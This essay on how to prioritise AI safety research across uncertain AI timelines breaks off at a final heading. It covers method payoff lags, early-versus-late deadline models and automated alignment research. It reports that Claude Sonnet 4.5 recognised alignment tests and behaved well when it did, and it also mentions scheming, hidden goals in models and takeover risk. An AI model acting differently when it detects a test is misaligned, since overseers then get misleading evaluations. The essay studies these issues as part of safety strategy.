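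The next table shows how much of its value a new method would keep if work on it began now and took as long as each of these. The percentages are linear interpolations between the dates in Kokotajlo's and Ord's March forecasts.

| Method | Early paper to use | Lag | Value left on Kokotajlo's forecast | Value left on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 2016 to January 2026 | 9 years | 27% | 59% |
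| Training on human preferences | June 2017 to January 2022 | 4.6 years | 49% | 78% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 to September 2025 | 2 years | 72% | 90% |

Three successes are a small sample, and a favorable one, because methods that never reached a deployed model have no lag to record. A researcher starting today doesn't know whether their method will reach one. On the other hand, much of the nine years for probes passed before a model like Gemini existed to monitor. One of the designs that Kramár and colleagues built on dates only from 2025. They also had an AI system search for better designs, and it found one that beat the earlier types, so future lags may be shorter.

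How long a project takes also depends on when you start counting. Sparse autoencoders took two years, but Amodei dates the research programme that produced them to 2014. Fast projects often use methods that other people spent years developing. If everyone switched to fast work, they could rely on existing methods for a while. That would be the right choice in a two-year window, but in a 12-year window they would probably run short of methods.

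The fastest work responds to a fault in a particular model. In 2026 OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model built for long tasks, after incidents of misbehaviour. The company turned the failures into tests and worked on the model's alignment and monitoring. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use. Work like this produces results within the life of a single model, so it keeps most of its value on almost any forecast of how much time remains.

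### Whether the benefits last, and whether they start early

A fast project may still help if the deadline turns out to be distant. Greenblatt expects most work for early deadlines to carry over well to later ones, but expects less benefit from work for later deadlines if the deadline comes early. Forethought adds that fast work builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if there is more time.

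The work itself can go out of date quickly, though. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes what happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Even then, Anthropic found the model no more misaligned on these measures than its predecessors, so some of the improvement was real. But tests that had worked on earlier models had become misleading within a generation. By contrast, Anthropic still used human feedback to train this model, eight years after the 2017 paper.

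In the worked comparison, the fast project scores higher even if its benefits don't last. If it added nothing in the 12-year window, its adjusted total would fall from 1.05 to 0.85, still above the slow project's 0.6. Early benefits from the slow project could matter more than whether the fast project's benefits last. If the slow project's partial results added three quarters of a point in each of the two shorter windows, its total would rise to 1.05, equal to the fast project's.

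Interpretability has produced partial results of this kind. Researchers are far from fully explaining how a large model works, but they have found internal signs of planning and of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. They have also extracted a goal that others had hidden in a model. But elaborate methods don't always beat simpler ones. Despite the work on sparse autoencoders, the best way to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested used the difference in the model's internal activity between just two prompts.

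### Two plans for interpretability

The DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely in favour of projects that make measurable progress on current safety problems. It wants its work to yield benefits within about ten years and particularly values work that does so in two to five. When its members explore something out of curiosity, they try to find out within two weeks whether it is promising.

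The team would keep much the same approach even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, because it thinks researchers make faster progress when they can check their results often. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it learned little in the first six months, because it was measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity rather than whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

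A research programme that is slow to pay off can still give quick feedback. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers who think they have found the circuit, or the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, can disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao sees a lot of progress by such measures. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen components with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in small models trained to be easy to understand. He thinks the field could eventually build a fully understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

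That is still a very long way from the models people worry about, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. He gives two reasons for trying. First, when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, for example if it might be scheming, understanding its mechanisms makes it easier to tell which one is right. Second, future AI will probably be very different from today's, and researchers who know why a method works are more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. If he is right, the slow programme has an advantage when there is a lot of time left, which is also when it would be able to finish.

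One reader of the DeepMind essay objected to planning by payoff date at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants part of the field to pursue it. But the team thinks many researchers already prefer such work for its own sake, so the next person to join should probably do something more practical.

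Under the payoff-lag rule, the two sides could agree completely about the deadline and still choose different research because they disagree about the chance of success. Suppose practical tools take two years and full understanding takes ten. To be as good a choice, full understanding must have three times the expected benefit of the tools on Kokotajlo's March forecast and about 1.6 times on Ord's. Many people would say that it does, if it is achievable, but the expected benefit has to include the chance of failure. If the programme has a 10% chance of working and otherwise produces nothing useful, success must be worth 30 times as much as the tools on Kokotajlo's forecast and 16 times on Ord's. Switching between the two forecasts changes the required value of success by a factor of about two, while moving between a 10% and a 50% chance of success changes it by a factor of five.

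One of Gao's readers defended the slow programme by arguing that research should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* likewise suggests that people could start long-term research now and AI systems could continue it, which would shorten the lag.

The number of people already doing each kind of work also matters. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on practical interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The estimates are rough, and some people appear on both lists. At the midpoints, reverse engineering has more than three times as many people. If returns are logarithmic, this split is best only if doubling the effort on reverse engineering is worth more than three times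 as much as doubling the effort on practical work, after allowing for the deadline. On Kokotajlo's forecast, doubling the effort on reverse engineering would have to be worth about ten times as much before allowing for the deadline. We doubt that many researchers would defend a ratio that high, so on these figures the DeepMind team's advice to newcomers looks right, even for someone who thinks reverse engineering should continue.

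## Whether early deadlines deserve more effort than their probability

In the worked comparison of a fast and a slow project, the fast one was the better choice only after an allowance for other people's work. The invented figures for that allowance stood for leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if the deadline falls at a particular time. If leverage were the same for every deadline, people could weight each deadline by its probability alone. If it were ten times as high for early deadlines as for later ones, someone who gave an early deadline a 10% chance should still give it slightly more weight than all later deadlines combined.

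### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with safety work aimed at human-level AI 20 to 70 years away. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the chance that one more unit of work solves a problem is inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will have received by its deadline. If S is the early problem and L the late one, the value of extra work on S relative to L is

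v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is the relevance of work done today (which nearsightedness lowers) and r is total effort by the deadline. The effort ratio is inverted because an extra year of work adds less to a larger total.

For the inputs, he collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Guesses | Median | Range |
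|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Extra work on early AI came out 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10, using the medians), even though late AI seemed more than four times as likely. This was mainly because many more people would eventually work on the late problem.

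This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially. Someone who raises the total so far by 1% then leaves it 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at either date, so future effort drops out of the formula:

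v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work done so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and, more weakly, that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

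The guesses are too few and too varied to support more than that. Combining the most extreme ones gives anything from 0.12 to 153 in the first model and from 0.17 to 17 in the second, though perhaps no single person held that combination. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's guesses to another's might reverse the conclusion. The guessers were also colleagues who had discussed the probabilities before giving them, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence.

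Uncertainty about future effort also favours the late problem, because the formula should use the average of 1/r rather than 1 divided by the average r. Suppose the early problem will receive 10,000 researcher-years and the late one either 20,000 or 180,000, with equal probability. An extra researcher-year on the late problem is then worth 28% as much as one on the early problem, because it would be very useful if few other people worked on the late problem. Using the late problem's average effort, which is ten times the early problem's, would give only 10%. With the 28% figure, the 3.3 falls to about 1.2.

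### Sharing out a field over time

The 3.3 figure applies to the next unit of work, so it isn't a reason for everyone to switch. The advantage shrinks as people move to the early problem. An extra unit of work is equally valuable on either problem once total effort on each is in proportion to its probability times relevance. On the median guesses, early AI should receive about a third as much effort as late AI, instead of a tenth. Most of the work would still go to the late problem, but people who start later could do much of it.

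Take a field of 1,000 researchers who face a deadline in either five years (25% likely) or ten (75% likely). Suppose each case needs entirely different work, returns are logarithmic and neither problem has received any work yet. In ten years the field can do 10,000 researcher-years of work, and it should plan to spend a quarter of them on the early case. It has to do that work in the first five years, which takes half of its staff. If the late deadline were 20 years away instead, the whole field should work on the early case for five years. In general, the share of today's researchers who should work on the early case is

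p × (years until the late deadline)/(years until the early deadline)

up to a maximum of 100%, where p is the probability of the early deadline.

Early deadlines can deserve more effort now than a share in proportion to their probability, even if they deserve only that share in the long run. This holds only if work aimed at later deadlines can wait, and serial research and recruitment often can't.

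### How fast the field grows, and why

The early period in the 2015 models ends in 2035. Kokotajlo's March forecast puts the chance of AI as good as top experts by then at roughly 70%, so the probability ratio of 0.22 is now far too low for that period. Cotton-Barratt called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to change it. With a cut-off five years from now, Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI gives a ratio of 0.25, close to the old median, and Greenblatt's 50% chance of fully automated AI research gives a ratio of 1.

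The effort ratio depends on how fast the field grows. In the earlier worked example, a field of constant size had done 2.5 times as much total work after 20 years as after five, while a field whose total effort grew by 25% a year had done 28 times as much. The table shows how many times as valuable early-focused work is as late-focused work when these ratios are used in the first model, with late AI 20 years away and the relevance ratio still 1.5.

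| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Field of constant size | Total effort growing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 0.9 | 11 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 3.8 | 43 |

Moving from Ord's forecast to Greenblatt's multiplies the value of early-focused work by four, while moving from no growth in the field to rapid growth multiplies it by 11. Two people who disagree about whether to focus on early deadlines may therefore learn more by comparing how fast they expect the field to grow than by comparing their forecasts of AI.

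Growth has been fast so far. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical safety work, such as policy and advocacy, and puts their growth at about 30% a year. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. But rates like these probably can't last for 20 years. The growing field in the example would need more than 170,000 researchers by the end, so 28 is probably a high estimate.

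The cause of the growth matters even more than its speed. If the field grows because existing work attracts newcomers, the second model applies. On Ord's forecast, early-focused work is then only 0.25 times as valuable as late-focused work, rather than 11 times, provided that past work helps equally with both deadlines. In the analysis, growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. This timing is weak evidence that progress in AI itself brought many people in, which would support the first model. Surveys asking newcomers why they joined would be better evidence, as would a comparison of similar universities with and without an AI safety programme.

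The answer probably differs by activity. A technical paper may attract a few researchers, while a good training programme can attract hundreds. Under the first model's medians, an hour of late-focused work would match an hour of early-focused work if it grew into 3.3 hours by the deadline and the early work didn't grow at all. Ord guesses that an hour of movement building might produce a hundred later hours, so recruitment could easily exceed that growth, though most research on a particular method probably couldn't. This fits Cotton-Barratt's own conclusion that people preparing for late AI should put much of their effort into attracting others.

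### Why Greenblatt favours early deadlines

Ord restarted the argument in March with an essay on broad timelines. Greenblatt replied that he agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people, or at least most labour weighted by quality, should still focus on early deadlines. He gave a high probability to early AI, and thought the same work achieves more if AI comes early because the problem is then more neglected, easier to target and riskier. He also expected people to think more practically about a danger that feels close.

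Ord accepts part of this in his essay for Forethought. He writes that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance that slow work comes too late. Levin, summarising Greenblatt's case in Multiplier, adds that a longer window would give world leaders time to take up the problem and existing projects time to produce results, so an extra person would make less difference.

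Nobody has measured how quickly leverage falls as the deadline gets later, but several people have guessed. Levin's multipliers make leverage nine times as high for deadlines before 2029 as for those after 2036. On LessWrong, one reader guessed that leverage falls about tenfold per decade, after allowing for alignment being easier with more time. Another guessed three- to fivefold. The 2015 medians imply a fifteenfold difference between periods whose midpoints are 35 years apart, or about twofold per decade. The recent guesses have leverage falling faster, but they come from people in much the same community and may share its mistakes.

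Whether early deadlines are neglected also depends on what the field already works on, and its emphasis may have reversed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt suspected then that people avoided preparing for early AI because they would probably look foolish afterwards. If AI had a 1% chance of coming soon, they would seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100. This year, Ord saw many more pleas for work on very short windows than on long ones, though he wasn't sure how the whole field divided its effort. One of his readers disagreed that the field was hedging well against early AI. The reader thought the field did too much alignment research and too little to lengthen the window, and that many people working on other problems never asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

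A survey of what deadlines researchers are working towards would help here, and it should be fairly cheap. If three quarters of alignment researchers already work on methods that matter only if the deadline comes before 2029, another researcher has much less reason to join them, whatever probability forecasters give to a deadline that early.

Safety work is easier to target if AI arrives early, because researchers can study something close to the system they are worried about. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models or transformers, the type of neural network they are built on. Someone preparing in early 2017 for the AI of 2026 would have had to guess at its design. Some methods carry over despite such changes, as training on human preferences did. The advantage of early arrival would be smaller if most safety methods carried over from one generation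 of models to the next, which researchers could check by testing old methods on each new model.

Greenblatt also expects work for early deadlines to do little harm if AI comes late. A reader doubted this, arguing that people at AI companies use the expectation of early AI to justify building it themselves, which speeds up the technology. This is a serious objection to some ways of preparing for early AI, but it applies less to research outside the companies that doesn't make models more capable.

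### Does more risk mean more leverage?

Greenblatt's claim that riskier cases offer more leverage holds only for people who are optimistic enough about success. Suppose each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the log odds of success. The resulting gain in the chance of success, p, then depends on the slope p(1 − p). If success is less likely with an early deadline than with a late one, the slope is steeper in the early case only when the two chances of success add up to more than 100%.

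The table compares three people who all think early AI is more dangerous. The last column is the 3.3 from the first model times the ratio of the slopes.

| Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Slope, early to late | Value of work, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The extra danger gives the first person another reason to work on the early case, but it gives the third a reason to work on the late one. They could choose opposite projects even if they agreed on every forecast and every guess about neglectedness.

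In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists both conclusions as separate considerations and calls the optimist's version "firefighting". If the overall risk is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early AI, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on early scenarios. The median catastrophe might happen in a world where AI arrives at the 20th percentile of forecast dates.

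Kokotajlo's four periods show how this could work. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if the deadline falls in the current presidential term, 90% in the next, 98% in the one after and 99% later. The overall risk of failure is then about 15%. The deadline has a 28% chance of falling in the current term, but that term accounts for 74% of the risk. If the chance of failure is constant within the term, the median failure comes at about the 19th percentile of the deadline distribution. With the lower chances of success used earlier (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%), the current term accounts for only 40% of the risk.

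The term with the most risk may not be the one where extra effort reduces risk the most. In the first case, the slope is also steepest in the current term, so it makes sense to focus on the current term's risk. In the second, the slope is less than half as steep in the current term as in any of the others, so extra effort would reduce risk least in the term where the risk is greatest.

### Planning for the windows where success is possible

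For pessimists, the argument becomes the familiar advice to "play to your outs", meaning to plan for the cases where success is still possible. Delaney reasons that someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should expect AI to have come late in the worlds where humanity survives, and might do more good by preparing for those worlds.

This advice holds only if a late deadline is reasonably likely as well as more hopeful. The pessimist in the table gives success a 2% chance if AI comes early and 30% if it comes late. If they consider only the slopes, they should favour the late case when its probability is above about 9%. But if work on the early case is ten times as neglected and 1.5 times as relevant, that threshold rises to 58%. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly arrive within three years should probably still work on the early case, even if success is unlikely.

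The reader who guessed at a tenfold fall per decade thought neglectedness would usually be the stronger consideration, and that the opposite result would require either a chance of success far below 1% or great confidence about how much effort alignment takes. The example shows that a 2% chance can be low enough when the two deadlines are about equally likely and neglectedness differs by less than tenfold. Still, the argument works only for someone who is very pessimistic about short windows and much less so about long ones.

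A pessimist about early deadlines can also try to delay AI. Preparing for a late deadline doesn't help if AI arrives early, but a successful delay makes a late deadline more likely. A delay is more useful if somebody has prepared for it. Still, a person who is sure that early deadlines are hopeless has more reason to work on getting ten years than to write a ten-year research plan, unless others are already working on delay.

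Such a pessimist should be swayed by evidence about short windows in particular, such as an alignment method that kept working across several large jumps in capability, in tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests. Slow progress on today's methods would support the pessimist's view only if there were some reason to expect better methods later, because if alignment is impossible, a late deadline offers no chance of success either.

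### What MacAskill and Taylor add

In January, two months before Greenblatt's reply to Ord, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor had questioned the case for early deadlines in the Forethought note that compares the automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They expect a different world at each date:

| End of | Who leads | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Much like today, with no binding agreements on advanced AI; progress after automation is very fast |
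| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, but quite possibly China | AI has spread through society for a decade; progress after automation is probably slower |
| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI is part of most institutions; people may have time to put many human-level AI workers to use |

Later dates give people more time to build up money, skills and understanding. MacAskill and Taylor note that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large in eight years. They accept that other people's efforts would grow too, and that an extra person might then find fewer good opportunities. The two 2015 models disagree on the same point. A larger movement gives a recruiter a reason to plan for 2035, but a researcher who recruits nobody mostly becomes a smaller part of the total.

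Their more original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the resulting future is better. They define takeover impact as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The value of that future could differ between the three dates. A rapid change in 2027 might let a few people seize power, while a later one might leave more of the future to authoritarian governments.

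### How they valued the future

In an appendix to the Forethought note, each author guessed four probabilities for each date. The probabilities in each row are conditional on no AI takeover and on good outcomes in the rows above.

| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
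| No other great catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different value systems can cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

The bottom row stands for the value of the future, because they assume that nearly all of the possible value lies in the best futures and that any of the four failures would rule these out. On Taylor's guesses, a future without takeover is about 30% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is about 55% more valuable. They summarise this as 30% to 50%. (The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 14%, but her four guesses multiply to 16%, which makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 instead of 93%.)

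In Taylor's reasoning for the first row, the middle date does best because most of the danger in 2027 comes from an American coup and most of the danger in 2045 comes from Chinese dominance. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 85% for 2027, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. By 2045, both figures are much lower, but the chance that China gains such an advantage has risen from 10% to 50%, and she thinks extreme concentration of power would then be about 50% likely.

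Yet the first row explains little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Without the two rows about values and reflection, 2035 would be only 4% better on Taylor's guesses and 6% better on MacAskill's. Those two rows also have the least support. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They initially expected longer timelines to be better, and changed their minds mainly because they had underestimated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes. They want readers to keep the idea of counting the value of the future, not their figures for it.

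The idea is sound, but for most decisions the correction is small. If the figures are right and the two cases are equally likely, an alignment researcher should prefer the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the 2035 case. If leverage falls threefold per decade, it falls by a factor of 2.4 over those eight years, which is more than enough. The value of the future would have to differ several times more than either of them guessed to overturn the case for early deadlines. Better evidence on the first row could come from China's progress in making its own advanced chips, and from how far AI companies let any one person control their strongest models. It is hard to think of similar evidence for the other two rows that could emerge within the next few years.

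### Different answers for different work

MacAskill and Taylor agree with Greenblatt more than the title of their note suggests, since they too favour 2027 for experienced people who can start work on preventing takeover immediately. They lean towards 2035 for funders because large sums are hard to spend quickly, and because slower progress might give donors longer to fund research done by AI systems. The case for early giving would be stronger if good projects could double their budgets within a year without much loss of quality.

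Third, the Forethought note tentatively recommends planning for 2045 in work that improves the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better. The value of such work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. The note argues that this chance rises with time, because the field would be larger and better informed, and slower progress would let developers supervise stronger AI systems with weaker ones they trust.

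How much this matters depends on how likely takeover is. If the chance of avoiding it were 50% for 2027 and 80% for 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.6 times as much at the later date. If the chances were 5% and 50%, it would be worth ten times as much. MacAskill and Taylor weren't sure whether people could improve the future more at later dates. People might understand the problem better by then, but they might also have less influence. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably lose some of that access if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

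The chance of avoiding takeover might not rise with time either. Today's models learn from human writing before any other training, which may make it easier to give them human values. The note contrasts them with an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. If AI in 2045 were more like the game-playing AI, a later deadline could be more dangerous despite the extra preparation. Of the objections to his view, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the argument for work on improving the future. He doubts that this work should get a large share of effort or that it has more leverage when the deadline is late, but he is very uncertain about both.

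Delaney adds that many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence if AI comes late. Suppose someone would be three times as effective from 2033 onwards. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives a 37% chance that the deadline will not have passed by then, so a year of their work in 2033 is worth about 1.1 times as much as a year now. A fall in leverage of about 10% by 2033 would cancel that advantage.

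He also thinks that anyone who expects the Trump administration to ignore calls for AI safety rules has a reason to plan for later deadlines, when someone else will be in office. This reason applies much more to advocates in the United States than to technical researchers, and it would no longer hold if the administration adopted strong rules. However, it is easier to switch from planning for early deadlines to planning for late ones than to switch the other way, as long as the work for late deadlines doesn't need an early start.

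Delaney thinks that, overall, the reasons for focusing on early deadlines are a bit stronger. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of the forecast, which falls in about 2033 on Ord's distribution and in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's. He calls this very simplistic, since people should really weigh their effect in every window. He also thinks people with the same forecast should plan for different dates, with staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts concentrating on very short windows and school pupils on longer ones.

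## Leaving research for AI systems to finish

An estimate that research will take ten years to pay off assumes that people will keep working at the speed they have so far. If AI systems take over part of the research, a programme that would have taken people a decade might take months. The time remaining would then be a poor guide to how much research can be done.

Researchers have drawn two contrasting conclusions from this. One is to start slow programmes even when the deadline looks close, because AI can finish them. The other is to postpone engineering-heavy work, because AI will soon do it cheaply.

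### What to start and what to postpone

In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued for starting research that AI systems could finish. Once AI systems can do research, people will have to tell them what to work on, and can direct a line of research only as well as they understand it. Even a hopelessly incomplete programme can serve as instructions, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov would therefore continue some work that would take people decades to make useful, particularly on decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason). Under the payoff-lag rule, such work has value only if the window may be long, whereas Nesov's argument requires only some time between AI becoming good at research and the deadline.

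The case for postponing research starts from the observation that AI has improved faster at writing code than at having ideas. At the start of 2025, one safety researcher decided not to start any large project without a clear reason to do it that year. They suggested assuming that coding time halves every year, so a project postponed for two years would need a quarter of the coding time. They judged that about half the papers they had worked on in 2024 were mistimed.

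The time saved depends on how much of a project is coding. A year-long project with eight months of coding would take six months if it were started in two years' time, while one with only two months of coding would still take ten and a half. The order of tasks also matters. Someone with six months of thinking and six months of coding to do will finish in about ten months by thinking first, and in twelve by coding first.

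Waiting for better AI systems rarely produces a result sooner, because a research team can adopt new tools halfway through a project. The usual comparison is to a spacecraft that leaves later with a better engine and overtakes an earlier one, but a spacecraft can't change its engine on the way. Waiting does save effort, which helps only if the researchers have other useful work to do in the meantime.

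Both arguments favour work that AI could not easily replace. If an AI team works ten times as fast as people, a year of human work that it could repeat saves it about five weeks. But if that year leads the AI team to a better question than it would have chosen, everything it does afterwards benefits. So researchers who expect AI to take over their research should write down the open problems, the concepts needed to state them, the reasons earlier attempts failed, and tests for recognising a solution. They can leave routine implementation to the AI, unless they need the results to decide what to do next or need the practice.

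Some data also take years to collect, however clever the researchers are. A reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gave the example of ageing research, where AI will be able to do more if people have already followed patients for a long time. The equivalent in alignment might be a record of how several generations of models behaved after the same safety training.

### Mathematics in days instead of years

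This year's results in mathematics show how much AI can speed up research when conditions are favourable. In September OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that after about 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI checked every step with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

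The agents had human groundwork to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of adding a smooth force, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on it. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used it on a simpler set of equations. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work, and its chief executive says the two approaches appear to be different. If Buckmaster is right that they are similar, the case is close to what Nesov had in mind, because a promising line of research that few people were pursuing led to the solution of a famous problem within days of somebody applying enough AI labour to it.

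The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem also shows the value of waiting. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof, translating it from a human proof into code that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and that mathematicians had expected the task to take years. One mathematician already had a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He says we learn a great deal from the result about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

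In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the human proof at about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff gave dozens of agents a blueprint drawn from 139 papers and books and directed their work, which took 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in one of the published arguments and worked around it.

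In a reply to Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël worried that a flawed programme could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. In Axiom's case, a flaw in the inherited work did little harm because Lean accepts only valid steps. But Lean cannot check whether a mathematical definition of an aligned agent describes anything people would want to build. If the definition is wrong, AI systems could prove thousands of correct theorems about it without getting any closer to a safe system. An alignment programme should therefore specify what evidence would show that it is mistaken.

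### AI systems doing alignment research

AI has also begun to do some alignment research by itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People may one day face the same problem when supervising AI more capable than they are. On the study's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

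The methods didn't always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no significant improvement. The company also says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score.

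In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each kind, five agents had up to 48 hours to find training methods that improved a small model's scores on several safety benchmarks without badly damaging its other abilities. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

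The study compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

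Whether a model can help align its successor is a more important test for the future. Chen and his co-authors had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early, mostly unaligned version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for so little work, but it shows only that AI can nearly match an existing result on failures people already know how to measure. The paper's other version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

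These studies also give mixed evidence on whether human groundwork helps. In the April study, giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point led to much better results than letting them choose their own. In the August study, 30 runs that began from a researcher's specific idea did no better than 30 that didn't, but all 60 began with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in a run on flattery, the agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a field's accumulated knowledge helps AI more than one person's suggested method.

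People also supplied the problems and the tests in both studies. The tests mattered a great deal, because when the August agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to others. Designing benchmarks may be harder to automate than using them. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published on October 30, 2026, studied AI agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas.

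Open-ended research has gone less well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing text.

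This supports the advice to leave the engineering to AI and keep working on the ideas, but there were only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the entries. It may also not hold for long, because companies have since released stronger models. The five-year grant for Fermat's Last Theorem is a reason to be cautious about planning five years of work on the assumption that AI can't do it.

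### When nobody can mark the answers

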